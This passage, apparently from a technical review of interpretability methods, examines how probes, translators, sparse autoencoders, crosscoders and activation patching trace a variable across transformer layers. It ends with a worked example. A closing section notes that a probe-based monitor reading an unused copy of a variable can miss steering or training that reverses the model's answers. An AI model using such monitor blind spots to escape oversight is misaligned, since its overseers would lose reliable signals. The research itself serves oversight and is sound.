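But part of the asymmetry follows from the definition, which subtracts the loss at the training layer rather than the best possible loss at the test layer. Suppose a translator can reach a loss of 5 at an early layer and 3 at a late one, and both layers use the same format, so their translators work equally well at either layer. The penalty is then −2 when the early layer's translator is tested at the late layer, and +2 in the other direction. Since the layers without the outliers are the earliest ones, where prediction is hardest, their penalties would be higher anyway. Subtracting $L_j(j)$ instead of $L_i(i)$ would leave only the extra loss from using another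 layer's translator.

A low penalty is also weak evidence about any single variable. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most variables affect few of them. If a translator distorts a variable that affects one token in 10,000, and each error adds 5 to that token's loss, the average rises by 0.0005. A probe for that variable could completely fail to transfer between two layers even when the penalty is negligible.

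### Drifting covariance

To see why translators fail at distant layers, Belrose and colleagues compared the layers' covariance matrices . Their measure treats two matrices $A$ and $B$ as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine:

$$\frac{\langle A, B\rangle_F}{\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert B\rVert_F}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. Multiplying either matrix by a positive constant doesn't change the similarity, so activations can grow with depth without lowering it.

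A few outlier dimensions can dominate this measure. Suppose one layer has a variance of 1 in each of 5,000 uncorrelated dimensions, and the next layer is the same except that two dimensions have a variance of 10,000. The similarity is only 0.025, although 4,998 dimensions haven't changed. In Pythia 12B, two outlier dimensions initially hid everything else. After the researchers removed them, similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew.

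Across pairs of layers, the translators' transfer penalty and the covariance similarity had a rank correlation of −0.78, so the penalty tended to be larger where the covariances differed more. But both measures change with the distance between the layers, so they would correlate to some degree even if neither affected the other. Partialling out distance, or comparing only pairs of layers the same distance apart, would be more informative.

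Covariance also can't show which information lies in which direction. If truth and sentence length are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a layer can swap their coordinates without changing the covariance matrix. The similarity is then 1, but a truth probe trained before the swap falls to chance after it.

### Reading a layer or predicting the output

Besides changing coordinates, a translator trained on the final output can learn to imitate part of what the remaining layers usually do. After the token "New", for example, a translator at layer 1 could predict "York" because the two often occur together in its training text, even if the model computes that continuation only in later layers. The translated prediction would then overstate what the model has computed by layer 1.

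Results from a learned translator are harder to interpret at the earliest layers. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained translators for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the two 32-billion-parameter models, the translator's top prediction at layer 1 already matched the model's final choice at about 20 per cent of positions, while the logit lens recovered almost nothing there. They conclude that information about the next token is present from the start but in directions that don't line up with the output. The translator may simply have learned which token most often follows the current one. Training the same kind of map on the token's embedding alone would show how much of the 20 per cent this explains.

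To study how the layers differ, Lombardo and colleagues also wrote each translator's matrix as $I + A_\ell$, where $I$ leaves activations unchanged, and found the directions along which $A_\ell$ makes its largest corrections. The similarity between neighbouring layers' directions rose over roughly the first fifth of the network, stayed nearly level through the middle three fifths, and fell over the last fifth. They measured similarity by the average cosine between two subspaces, which is about 0.33 even for random subspaces that each span 15 per cent of the dimensions.

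These directions show where a layer's format has to change, but they don't include everything the output depends on. If a variable already has its final code, the translator can leave it unchanged, and it won't appear in $A_\ell$. High similarity in the middle of the network therefore means that neighbouring translators make corrections along similar directions, not that the code is stable.

A learned map's training target also affects whether a probe transfers between layers. A tuned lens isn't trained to restore variables that don't affect the next token. If the network has rotated such a variable, the lens may leave it rotated, and the transferred probe will fail even though a simple change of coordinates would have worked. Fitting the map to another layer's activations avoids this problem because the loss counts errors in all directions. *Jump to Conclusions* (Din and colleagues, 2023)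 fits maps of this kind.

A least-squares map between activations can still predict later computation. If later layers often add one component when another is present, the map will learn to add it too. A readout based on the network's derivatives, like the one used to follow concepts through looped models, instead measures how a small change at one layer would affect later ones. It therefore depends on the network's computation rather than on correlations in the data.

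### Translators in weather models

In a weather model, a translated activation can be viewed directly as a forecast. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, studied GraphCast (16 processing blocks), Aurora (48) and ArchesWeather (32). As in a transformer language model, each block adds its output to the state it receives. An encoder turns observations into the first state, and a decoder turns the last state into a forecast.

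Beylich and colleagues trained translators on forecasts for 2020 by minimising the squared difference between a translated state and a later one, and they applied the same translator at every location. In GraphCast, the target was the final state. Aurora and ArchesWeather change the resolution and the number of channels across their layers, so their translators work in stages. A channel is one coordinate of the state, and its values at all locations form a map of the world.

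The patterns in many channels changed abruptly between depths without translators, but developed smoothly and gained detail with them. Translators also made the covariance matrices of different blocks much more alike, although less so in ArchesWeather. Beylich and colleagues infer that most of the drift in the untranslated states is a change of coordinates, and attribute the rest to nonlinear changes as the model builds its forecast.

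The smooth patterns are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A translator's output is the best linear prediction of the final channel, so it should resemble that channel from the start and improve as the model's forecast develops. The covariance comparison has a similar weakness because it ignores overall size. A translator that recovered only a tenth of the variance in the final state, evenly across all directions, would still have a similarity of 1.

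Decoding the translated states into forecasts gives a more direct test. Errors fell with nearly every added block, and translated states gave better forecasts than untranslated ones at every depth. Even before the first block, errors for most variables were well below those of a forecast of no change in the weather. In GraphCast, the squared error was about 30 to 70 per cent of that forecast's. The predicted changes in the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the full model.

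At this point the model's mesh points haven't exchanged any information through the processing blocks. Beylich and colleagues conclude that the encoder and decoder produce much of the large-scale forecast themselves. But the translator between them is trained to predict the model's final state. Given two consecutive weather maps, even a linear function could learn to continue a pattern's movement, so some of the early forecast may come from the translator, just as a tuned lens may supply a common next word.

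### One dictionary for all layers

A map compares whole activations, whereas a sparse autoencoder, like those trained on the Othello models, approximates each one as a sum of features:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

where $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$ and $z_k$ is its strength, which an encoder computes. Nobody has to choose the variables in advance. But if researchers train a separate autoencoder at each layer, feature 12 at layer 5 has no particular relation to feature 12 at layer 6.

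Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* by training one autoencoder on all layers together. It treats each layer's activation as a separate example and allows 32 active features per example. The encoder applies the same weights at every layer, so each feature works like a fixed probe with a threshold. If the residual stream preserved features in a stable code, we would expect a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on.

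Across ten million tokens, most features in the Pythia models studied were active at several layers. On a single prompt, however, most were active at only one layer, and that layer could differ between tokens. The researchers measured this spread by treating a feature's strengths across layers as a probability distribution and computing its variance, which is zero for a feature active at one layer and large for one spread over many layers.

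Combining all tokens, the average variance within a feature was 54 to 88 per cent of the variance for all features together. For a single token, it was only about 1 to 10 per cent of the feature's own total. These percentages are shares of variance, not of features that persist. As a rough example, in a 12-layer model with activity spread evenly over the layers, a single-token share of 5 per cent and an all-token share of 70 per cent give a variance of about 0.42. This is between the variance of a feature active equally at two neighbouring layers (0.25) and that of one active equally at three (0.67).

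A feature can disappear from this dictionary even if the network keeps the feature's direction unchanged. Only the 32 strongest features count at each layer, so new features can push an old one out. Activations also grow with depth, so standardising them shrinks an old component of constant size. The experimenter could check for this by taking the encoder's scores before the cut-off and correlating them between successive layers.

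Lawson and colleagues also used tuned-lens translators to convert every layer to the output format before training the dictionary. If features disappeared mainly because coordinates changed, this should have kept them active across many more layers. Activity for a single token spread over somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern stayed much the same. When all tokens were combined, the variance within a feature actually fell to between 37 and 41 per cent of the total. This suggests that the translators remove only a small part of the turnover, though it doesn't show whether the rest comes from re-encoding or from features falling below the cut-off.

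### A separate direction at every layer

The shared dictionary assumes that a feature has the same direction at every layer. Crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced in a preliminary research note, drop this assumption. A crosscoder gives each feature one strength for all layers but a separate direction at each layer:

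$$h_\ell \approx b_\ell + \sum_k z_k d_{k,\ell}$$

A feature therefore persists if $d_{k,\ell}$ keeps a substantial length over a range of layers, even if its direction rotates too far for one fixed probe to read it at all of them. The length of $d_{k,\ell}$ measures how strongly the feature contributes at layer $\ell$, and the cosine between $d_{k,5}$ and $d_{k,6}$ measures how far its direction turns between layers 5 and 6.

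The same idea works for stages of training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow linguistic features across saved versions of a model. Features shared between versions indicate concepts that the model has kept.

However, a crosscoder can merge two variables that merely co-occur. In the earlier example, an early layer represents whether the city and country match, and a later layer represents whether the statement is true. These variables have the same value on plain statements, so merging them into a single feature would mean one fewer active feature on every such statement. The dictionary would then show one persistent variable with a changing direction, although the network had replaced one variable with another. Training on enough negated statements, where the two variables differ, would favor separate features.

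Lawson and colleagues considered a similar design that joins all layers' activations into one long vector, but decided against it. In that design, each feature has a single strength for the whole network, so one can't plot how its strength changes with depth. Computing that strength also requires activations from every layer, so a feature assigned to layer 3 may depend on information that only appears at layer 20. A crosscoder can show that activity at two layers is correlated, but showing what was available at layer 3 requires a readout restricted to that layer.

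### Matching separate dictionaries

Researchers can also train a separate dictionary at each layer and then look for matching features. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) matched features between layers of Gemma 2, using published dictionaries of about 16,000 features per layer. Their method pairs every feature at one layer with exactly one feature at another, minimising the total squared distance between the paired features' weights. Before matching, they rescale the weights by each feature's activation threshold to account for activations growing with depth.

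A language model judged the matches by comparing descriptions of the paired features and labeling them as the same, possibly the same or different. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. Almost no pairs in the first layers counted as the same, but the proportion began to rise after layer 10.

The low scores in early layers may partly come from the dictionaries. At layers 2, 3 and 4, the average number of active features was 141, 59 and 125, so neighbouring dictionaries divided the activations differently. When Balagansky and colleagues chose dictionaries with more similar averages, matched features predicted the next layer's activations better. One-to-one matching also pairs every feature with another, even when no good match exists.

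Another test was to skip a layer of the model and reconstruct its output from matched features. This caused little loss from layer 10 onwards. But a layer's output is often close to its input, so good reconstruction doesn't require good matching. In a comparison of layers 20 and 21, passing on the earlier layer's reconstruction without matching any features caused less loss than using the matched reconstruction. This result fits the idea that activations change little between these layers, but it doesn't show that individual features were matched correctly.

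Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, used a simpler rule that also allows several features to share a predecessor. For each feature after a layer of Gemma 2 2B, they compared its decoder vector with those of features in the preceding residual stream, the attention output and the feed-forward output, and took the feature with the highest cosine similarity in each. A close match only in the preceding stream suggests that the feature was already there, while one only in the feed-forward output suggests that the layer created it.

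They checked these matches on general text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code by testing whether a feature and its supposed predecessor were active on the same token. In the first six layers, many features had no active predecessor or had one only in the preceding stream. From about layer 16, the share inherited only from the preceding stream rose, and after layer 18 the share that came only from the feed-forward part fell. Later layers therefore seem to create fewer new features. Removing a feature's closest match also switched the feature off more often than removing one chosen at random from its five closest matches.

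These studies report different feature lifetimes, but their results need not conflict. Lawson and colleagues ask whether a feature is active at several layers for one token, while Balagansky and colleagues ask whether two features have the same meaning in general. A feature about physics could match one five layers later even if the two were rarely active on the same token. Lawson and colleagues' criterion is closer to what is needed to trace a variable through one computation.

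Matching features between layers also requires a baseline from dictionaries trained on the same layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists differences between training runs among the known problems of sparse autoencoders. If two dictionaries trained on the same layer share only 60 per cent of their features, a match rate of 55 per cent between neighbouring layers would be evidence of high persistence.

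### Where decoder cosine misses the link

Two features with different directions may still be closely connected, because a later feature can depend on both an earlier feature and what the layer adds. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for these combinations between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M. Each combines a feature $s$ in the residual stream before the layer with a feature $u$ in the feed-forward output, and has a target feature $t$ in the residual stream after the layer.

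They ranked combinations by how much more active the target was when both other features were present than their separate effects would predict:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[z_t]}{\text{sd}(z_t)}$$

They then removed $u$'s contribution from the feed-forward output and measured how far the target's strength changed. A change of at least two standard deviations counted as a strong effect. They repeated the test on a selection of combinations from Gemma-3-4B:

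| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations tested | 262,735 | 30,000 highest-ranked |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effects with both cosines to the target below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects with both cosines to the target below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

In Pythia, a high cosine between $u$ and the target is a useful clue that two features are connected, but a low one is poor evidence that they are unconnected. Of the combinations with a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2 per cent had a strong effect. These 2,254 strong effects were only about 6 per cent of the total. Cosine was a better guide in Gemma, though the comparison there covers only the highest-ranked combinations.

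A threshold can produce such a link. Suppose the target's score is the projection onto $(1,1,1)/\sqrt{3}$, and the target becomes active when this score exceeds 1. An earlier feature contributes $(1,0,0)$ and the layer adds $(0,1,0)$. Each has a cosine of 0.58 with the target's direction and contributes 0.58 to its score, too little to activate it alone. Together they contribute 1.15, so the target is active, but removing either one deactivates it.

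Droste and colleagues calculated the 88 per cent from cases where the layer's addition changes the target, which excludes features that simply pass through. They also counted combinations, so one target can appear many times with different partners. The figure is therefore not the share of persistent features that cosine misses.

The criterion for a strong effect may also be easy to meet for rare features. Suppose the target has a strength of 1 on 1 per cent of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.1, so a 20 per cent drop when it is active is already two standard deviations. Reporting the drop as a share of the target's usual active strength would distinguish features that depend on the layer's addition from features that the addition only adjusts.

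## Interventions and the tracing of a variable

Droste and colleagues had to remove one feature and measure another to find out which features depended on which. Tracing a variable through a network requires a similar step. A transfer matrix shows where a fixed probe can read the variable, but the probe may read a copy that no later layer uses, and later layers may use a code that the probe misses.

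Most of the experiments below use activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes.

### A readable quotient that the output doesn't read

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The input gives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and the answer is

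$$\left\lfloor N/B^D \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For example, with $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the quotient rounds down to 15, and the answer is also 15. Three 10-layer networks, trained from different random seeds, correctly answered 99.8 per cent of new combinations of number and base.

The formula suggests that the network computes the power $B^D$, then the quotient, then the remainder. Linear probes seemed to confirm this. At the token that holds $D$, they predicted the power almost perfectly after the first layer and the quotient with an $R^2$ of 0.96 two layers later. The final answer became readable at the output positions in layers near the end of the network.

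Darade and Thorat then patched only what the output positions receive from the $D$ token, at every layer. When the replacement came from an input with a different $D$, the networks gave that input's answer in 99.84 per cent of cases. When it came from an input with a different $N$ or a different $B$, they never changed their answer. The quotient depends on all three numbers, so if the output positions were using the quotient stored at this token, all three replacements should have had an effect. The output positions therefore take only the digit position from the $D$ token.

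They also read it early. Blocking their attention to the $D$ token in the last six layers left accuracy at 99.75 per cent, and blocking it in the last eight lowered accuracy only to 91 per cent. Extending the block by one more layer, to the network's second, lowered accuracy to 35 per cent. That layer reads the first layer's output at the token, before the quotient is most readable there.

The study's title is broader than its evidence. A search for a small set of sufficient attention routes found that $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output positions mostly separately, and Darade and Thorat didn't analyze the computation there. The network may still compute a quotient at the output, but the patching rules out that it uses the one the probes found.

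The network holds a quotient that it doesn't need, partly because even random weights can make the quotient readable. Probes could read it from untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as from trained ones. At the $D$ token, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's score for the quotient and a perfect score. Even a random layer mixes the three inputs into hundreds of nonlinear combinations, from which a linear fit can build many functions. A regression on the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached only 0.50, so this simpler baseline would not have revealed the problem.

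A transfer matrix wouldn't have revealed that the quotient was unused either, because a probe for the quotient could still work at many layers and produce a filled square. Recomputing the matrix on an untrained copy of the network would be an easy check.

### When an unused copy could still be used

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies a three-layer network that computes six intermediate vectors between the question and the answer instead of writing out its reasoning in words. In the simplest task, the network receives three numbers. It must multiply the first two and add 1, then multiply the result by the third and add 1 again, all modulo 50.

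A probe could read the intermediate result at all six steps. To see which steps affect the answer, Liang and Pan changed the second number, which normally makes the answer wrong, and patched in activations from the original run at one position at a time. Patching the marker just before the first step restored every answer at one depth. Patching the first step restored about 80 per cent, and patching the second restored about 70 per cent in the earlier layers. Patching the later steps restored none, although the probe could read the result there with almost complete confidence.

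Liang and Pan also blocked the answer position's attention to all but one of these positions. Any one of the first four steps was then enough to recover most of the accuracy, so the third and fourth steps hold a copy that the network can use if it has no other. When only one of them is patched, the answer position presumably still gets the wrong value from the first two steps. A patch with no effect therefore shows that the network didn't depend on that copy in that run, but not that it can't read the copy.

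### A value that moves between tokens

Probes can also miss a variable because they are applied in the wrong place. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on programs with 16 assignments, such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", followed by a request for the value of one letter. The transformer had to follow a chain of up to four assignments and ignore the others. It answered correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

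The researchers first tested whether the network keeps a record of the values of all 26 letters as it processes the program. They trained linear probes to predict every letter's current value at the end of each line. At the best layer, the probes predicted 30.87 per cent of the assigned values correctly, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing among ten digits, but they got the complete record right only 8.9 per cent of the time.

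Patching showed what the network does instead. The researchers made a second version of each program in which the number at the start of the chain was different, and copied activations from it at one layer and one token. If the answer changed to the new number, the number must have passed through that point. In programs where the answer wasn't on one of the first lines, the number moved from line to line along the right-hand sides of the chain, mostly between layers 6 and 9. It reached the queried letter at around layer 10, and attention heads in layer 11 moved it to the final colon, where the network gives its answer. (When the number was on the first line, the network often used a shortcut from early in training and sent it to the colon almost at once.)

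The 30.87 per cent score is compatible with the patching results because the two concern different variables at different tokens. The probes tested for all 26 values at the line breaks, while the patches traced one value along the chain. The low score also doesn't mean that the network's code is nonlinear. At the right-hand sides, Wu and colleagues used linear classifiers to identify 10 directions for numbers and 26 for letter names. Swapping only the number directions between two programs changed the answer as intended in 92.17 per cent of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87.08 per cent.

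A transfer matrix for a single token position would be misleading for this network. The number would seem to appear suddenly in the last layers at the colon, while at the line where the chain starts it might stay readable in every layer, even long after the network had copied it to another token. A matrix that follows the value needs a pair of a layer and a token for each row and column. One attention head helps with both the second and third steps along the chain, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence that the number has a similar code at both. Training a classifier to read the number at one right-hand side and applying it at the next would test this directly.

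Patching can also fail to trace a variable. In programs with four assignments in the chain, patching any single token after the second one had no effect, even though the network still answered correctly. The value may have reached the answer by several routes, so that no single route was necessary.

### Vectors that steer without a readable answer

A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, that it would otherwise need examples for. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built such vectors for 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector is the average activation at the last token of prompts with worked examples, minus the average for the same prompts without examples. Adding the vector to the residual stream at one layer often makes the model do the task without examples.

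Nadaf compared steering with the logit lens. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the correct answer was almost never among the lens's top ten tokens at any layer. The most striking case was the capitals task in the Llama-3.1-8B base model. With the best prompt wording, layer and strength, steering reached an accuracy of 0.88, while the lens never exceeded 0.056.

This gap is partly a result of how the two numbers were obtained. The lens readings come from runs without steering, in which the model named only 8 per cent of the capitals, so there was little for the lens to find. Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs, where it still reached at most 0.078 on this task. But at the last layer the lens gives the model's own next token, so it should succeed there when the model has been steered to the right capital. It probably scored low because steering counted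 as successful if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens was scored on the first token alone.

Two stronger readouts were also inconclusive. One was a translator for each layer that could rescale and shift coordinates but not rotate them, so it couldn't have recovered a rotated code. The other, a small neural network trained to name the answer, found it in 5 of the 10 cases. Nadaf regards the remaining five as invisible to every decoder tried, but the test words never appeared in this network's training data, so on many tasks it had to produce answers it had never been trained to give. On capitals in the Gemma base model it scored zero, while the plain logit lens scored 0.93. Three of the five remaining cases also come from the same task, naming an object's colour. On that task, a control trained with shuffled answers did at least as well as the real probe,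 so the test could not have detected anything.

Nadaf plausibly suggests that the vectors are instructions to the model rather than answers. Vectors for capitals worked best at around layer 6 in the Llama base model, whereas the lens usually found answers after layer 20, if it found them at all. Translating the vectors into vocabulary mostly gave unrelated tokens, even for tasks where steering succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. If Nadaf is right, the variable at layer 6 is which task to perform, so a readout for "Paris" would miss it. A probe trained to distinguish tasks might detect it easily.

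### Putting late activations into early layers

Back-patching copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used it on questions with two steps, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model first has to find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. They also inserted activations into another prompt and had the model describe them. They found that Lennon usually becomes available in the early layers, at the end of the word "Imagine", and that the answer appears in later layers, at the last token.

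Researchers suspected that the second step sometimes starts too late, in layers that no longer contain the fact it needs. To test this, they recorded the activation at one token after a late layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the recorded activation at the same token in an earlier layer. The model continued from there, so the layers in between processed that token a second time.

The model had answered each test question incorrectly, even though it could answer each step separately. Across six models, back-patching gave the right answer to between 32 and 66 per cent of these questions for at least one pair of layers. A model with 32 layers has nearly 500 such pairs, and the successful ones were identified using the correct answer, so these figures don't show how much a fixed pair would help. Biran and colleagues say that this isn't a practical way to run a model. Inserting activations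 from unrelated prompts at the same pairs of layers would show how many of the successes come from disturbing the model often enough.

The late activation differs from the early one only by what the layers in between have added. If these additions had no effect on the early layers, the second run would be the same as the first, so the corrected answers come from the additions. An ordinary transformer, unlike a looped one, never receives its own late activations at an early layer during training. The successes therefore suggest that at least part of the late code is in a form that early layers can already use, which is the causal counterpart of backward transfer.

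Back-patching gives incomplete evidence that early layers can use late codes, because nobody chose a variable in advance and checked that the early layers read it. An addition could also help by weakening a wrong association. The source layer isn't always late, either. In LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching at the end of "Imagine" worked best with activations from the lower layers, so those successes involve codes from nearby layers. At the last token, activations from the upper layers worked well when inserted into lower layers, which is better evidence that early layers can use late codes.

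Another result from the study, however, suggests that the code for the performer at the token "Imagine" changes to a format that suits the output. When the researchers took activations at that token from later layers and asked the model to describe them in another prompt, it rarely named Lennon unless they inserted the activation after the final layer.

### A procedure for tracing one variable

These studies suggest combining probes with interventions. For a variable that the experimenter can label, and a set of tokens where it may be, the steps are as follows:

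1. Train a probe at each layer, and at each token position that could hold the variable. Train the same probes on an untrained copy of the network.
2. Test every probe at every other layer, and score the matrix both by AUC and by accuracy. Where accuracy fails and AUC holds, only the threshold has gone wrong.
3. Where AUC fails as well, fit a general map between the two layers without the variable's labels, and carry the old probe through it.
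4. Change the variable's code at layer $i$, let the network continue, and read the result at layer $j$ with layer $j$'s own probe.
5. Measure what the same change does to the output. Then repeat it at later layers to find out when the network stops using that code.

Step 4 needs a correction. If the experimenter adds a vector $v$ at layer $i$, the residual stream carries $v$ forward by default, and a later probe may register it even if no layer has read it. The part that the network itself has contributed is

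$$\Delta_{i\to j} = w_j\cdot(h'_j - h_j) - w_j\cdot v$$

where $h_j$ and $h'_j$ are the activations at layer $j$ without and with the change. If $\Delta$ is zero, the probe's response is just the added vector passing by. A negative value (for a positive change) means that later layers have removed some of it.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical five-layer network that judges whether statements are true, the stream has two coordinates, $A$ and $B$. The variable $y$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one. The stream also contains two quantities unrelated to $y$, $n$ in coordinate $A$ and $m$ in coordinate $B$, each with a standard deviation of 1.

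| After layer | Coordinate $A$ | Coordinate $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $y + n$ | $m$ |
| 3 | $y + n$ | $3(y + n) + m$ |
| 4 | $y + n + 3$ | $3(y + n) + m$ |
| 5 | 0 | $3(y + n) + m$ |

Layer 3 copies the content of $A$ into $B$, multiplied by three. Layer 4 shifts $A$ by a constant, and layer 5 clears $A$. The network outputs "true" if $B$ is above zero at the end.

The AUC of the probes trained for each layer is almost flat, at 0.92 for layers 1 to 4 and 0.91 for layer 5. The probes at layers 3 and 4 read only $A$, even though $B$ now has a larger copy, because $B$ adds only the noise $m$ to what $A$ already provides.

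The transfer matrix, with AUC first and accuracy second, is more informative:

| Probe from | Tested at layers 1 and 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 to 3 | 0.92, 84% | 0.92, 84% | 0.92, 51% | 0.50, 50% |
| Layer 4 | 0.92, 51% | 0.92, 51% | 0.92, 84% | 0.50, 50% |
| Layer 5 | 0.50, 50% | 0.91, 83% | 0.91, 83% | 0.91, 83% |

The AUC shows that the early probes keep working until layer 5. The accuracy suggests that the code changes at layer 4, but this is only an offset. The last row shows that the code read at layer 5 was already present at layer 3. Between layers 3 and 4 there are two copies, and the table doesn't show which one the network uses.

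A linear map fitted on statements like these to predict layer 2's activations, $A$, from layer 5's, $B$, explains 95 per cent of the variance in $A$. Through this map, the layer-2 probe reaches 0.91 at layer 5, as good as that layer's own probe, so the failed transfer came from a change of direction. Suppose that layer 3 had instead worked out the truth value afresh and written $3y$ into $B$. The old probe would then do even better through the map, but the map's poor fit would again be a warning sign. It would explain only 45 per cent of the variance in $A$, because the material $n$ wouldn't have been carried along.

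For the interventions, take the false statements, of which the network wrongly calls 17 per cent true, and push them towards the true ones:

| Change | Layer 4's probe | Layer 5's probe | False statements called true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 17% |
| Add 2 to $A$ after layer 2 | +2 | +6 | 83% |
| Add 2 to $A$ after layer 3 | +2 | 0 | 17% |
| Add 6 to $B$ after layer 3 | 0 | +6 | 83% |

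After the change at layer 2, the output of layer 4's probe rises by 2. It would rise by the same amount if no layer had read $A$, so $\Delta$ is zero. Layer 5's probe does not use $A$, so its rise of 6 must come from a layer that read $A$ and wrote to $B$. A layer-by-layer comparison of the two runs shows that $B$ first differs at layer 3.

The same push to $A$ one layer later has no effect on the answers. Layer 4's own probe has the best possible AUC for its layer, but it reads a copy of the variable that the network no longer uses. Pushing $B$ changes the answers without changing that probe's output.

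### One direction or one for each layer

A fixed direction is adequate for monitoring wherever its AUC stays close to that of each layer's own probe, though each layer may still need its own threshold. The network doesn't have to use that direction, as long as the copy of the variable read along it agrees with the copy the network uses. Steering the model or training it further can make the two copies differ, and a monitor on the unused copy will then keep giving the old value. In the worked example, the probe at layer 4 doesn't detect a change that reverses most of the network's answers on false statements.

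Steering has stricter requirements. The vector must be added before the last layer that reads the code, and a transfer matrix can't show which layer that is. Gemma's preference vectors stopped having an effect above layer 35, although the probes still worked there. The vector must also lie along the direction that later layers read, so the probe's weights may be the wrong vector to add. In the example, layer 4's probe has weights $(1, 0)$, while the difference between the class averages is $(2, 6)$. Adding the weights has no effect at any strength, but adding the difference raises the share of false statements called true to 83 per cent. It makes sense to try both, with random vectors of the same length for comparison.

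If the transfer matrix falls into blocks, each block needs its own direction, and a code that drifts may need a new one every few layers. When labels are scarce, a general map between layers can produce these directions from a single well-trained probe, provided that the map works on examples that break the variable's usual correlations with other variables. Even a good translated probe has to be tested for its effect on the output before it is used for steering, because the map only preserves what a probe can read.

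A failed transfer alone is poor evidence that a layer no longer encodes the variable. A probe trained on that layer may still find the variable in another direction, as at layer 5 of the example. The variable may also have moved to another token, as in the symbolic programs, or its code may be nonlinear. An intervention can show that something has survived even when every probe fails, because whatever an early layer contributes to the answer has to pass through the residual stream at each later layer, at one token or another. If changing the variable at layer 5 changes the output, then layer 20 must hold either the variable or something the network has computed from it.
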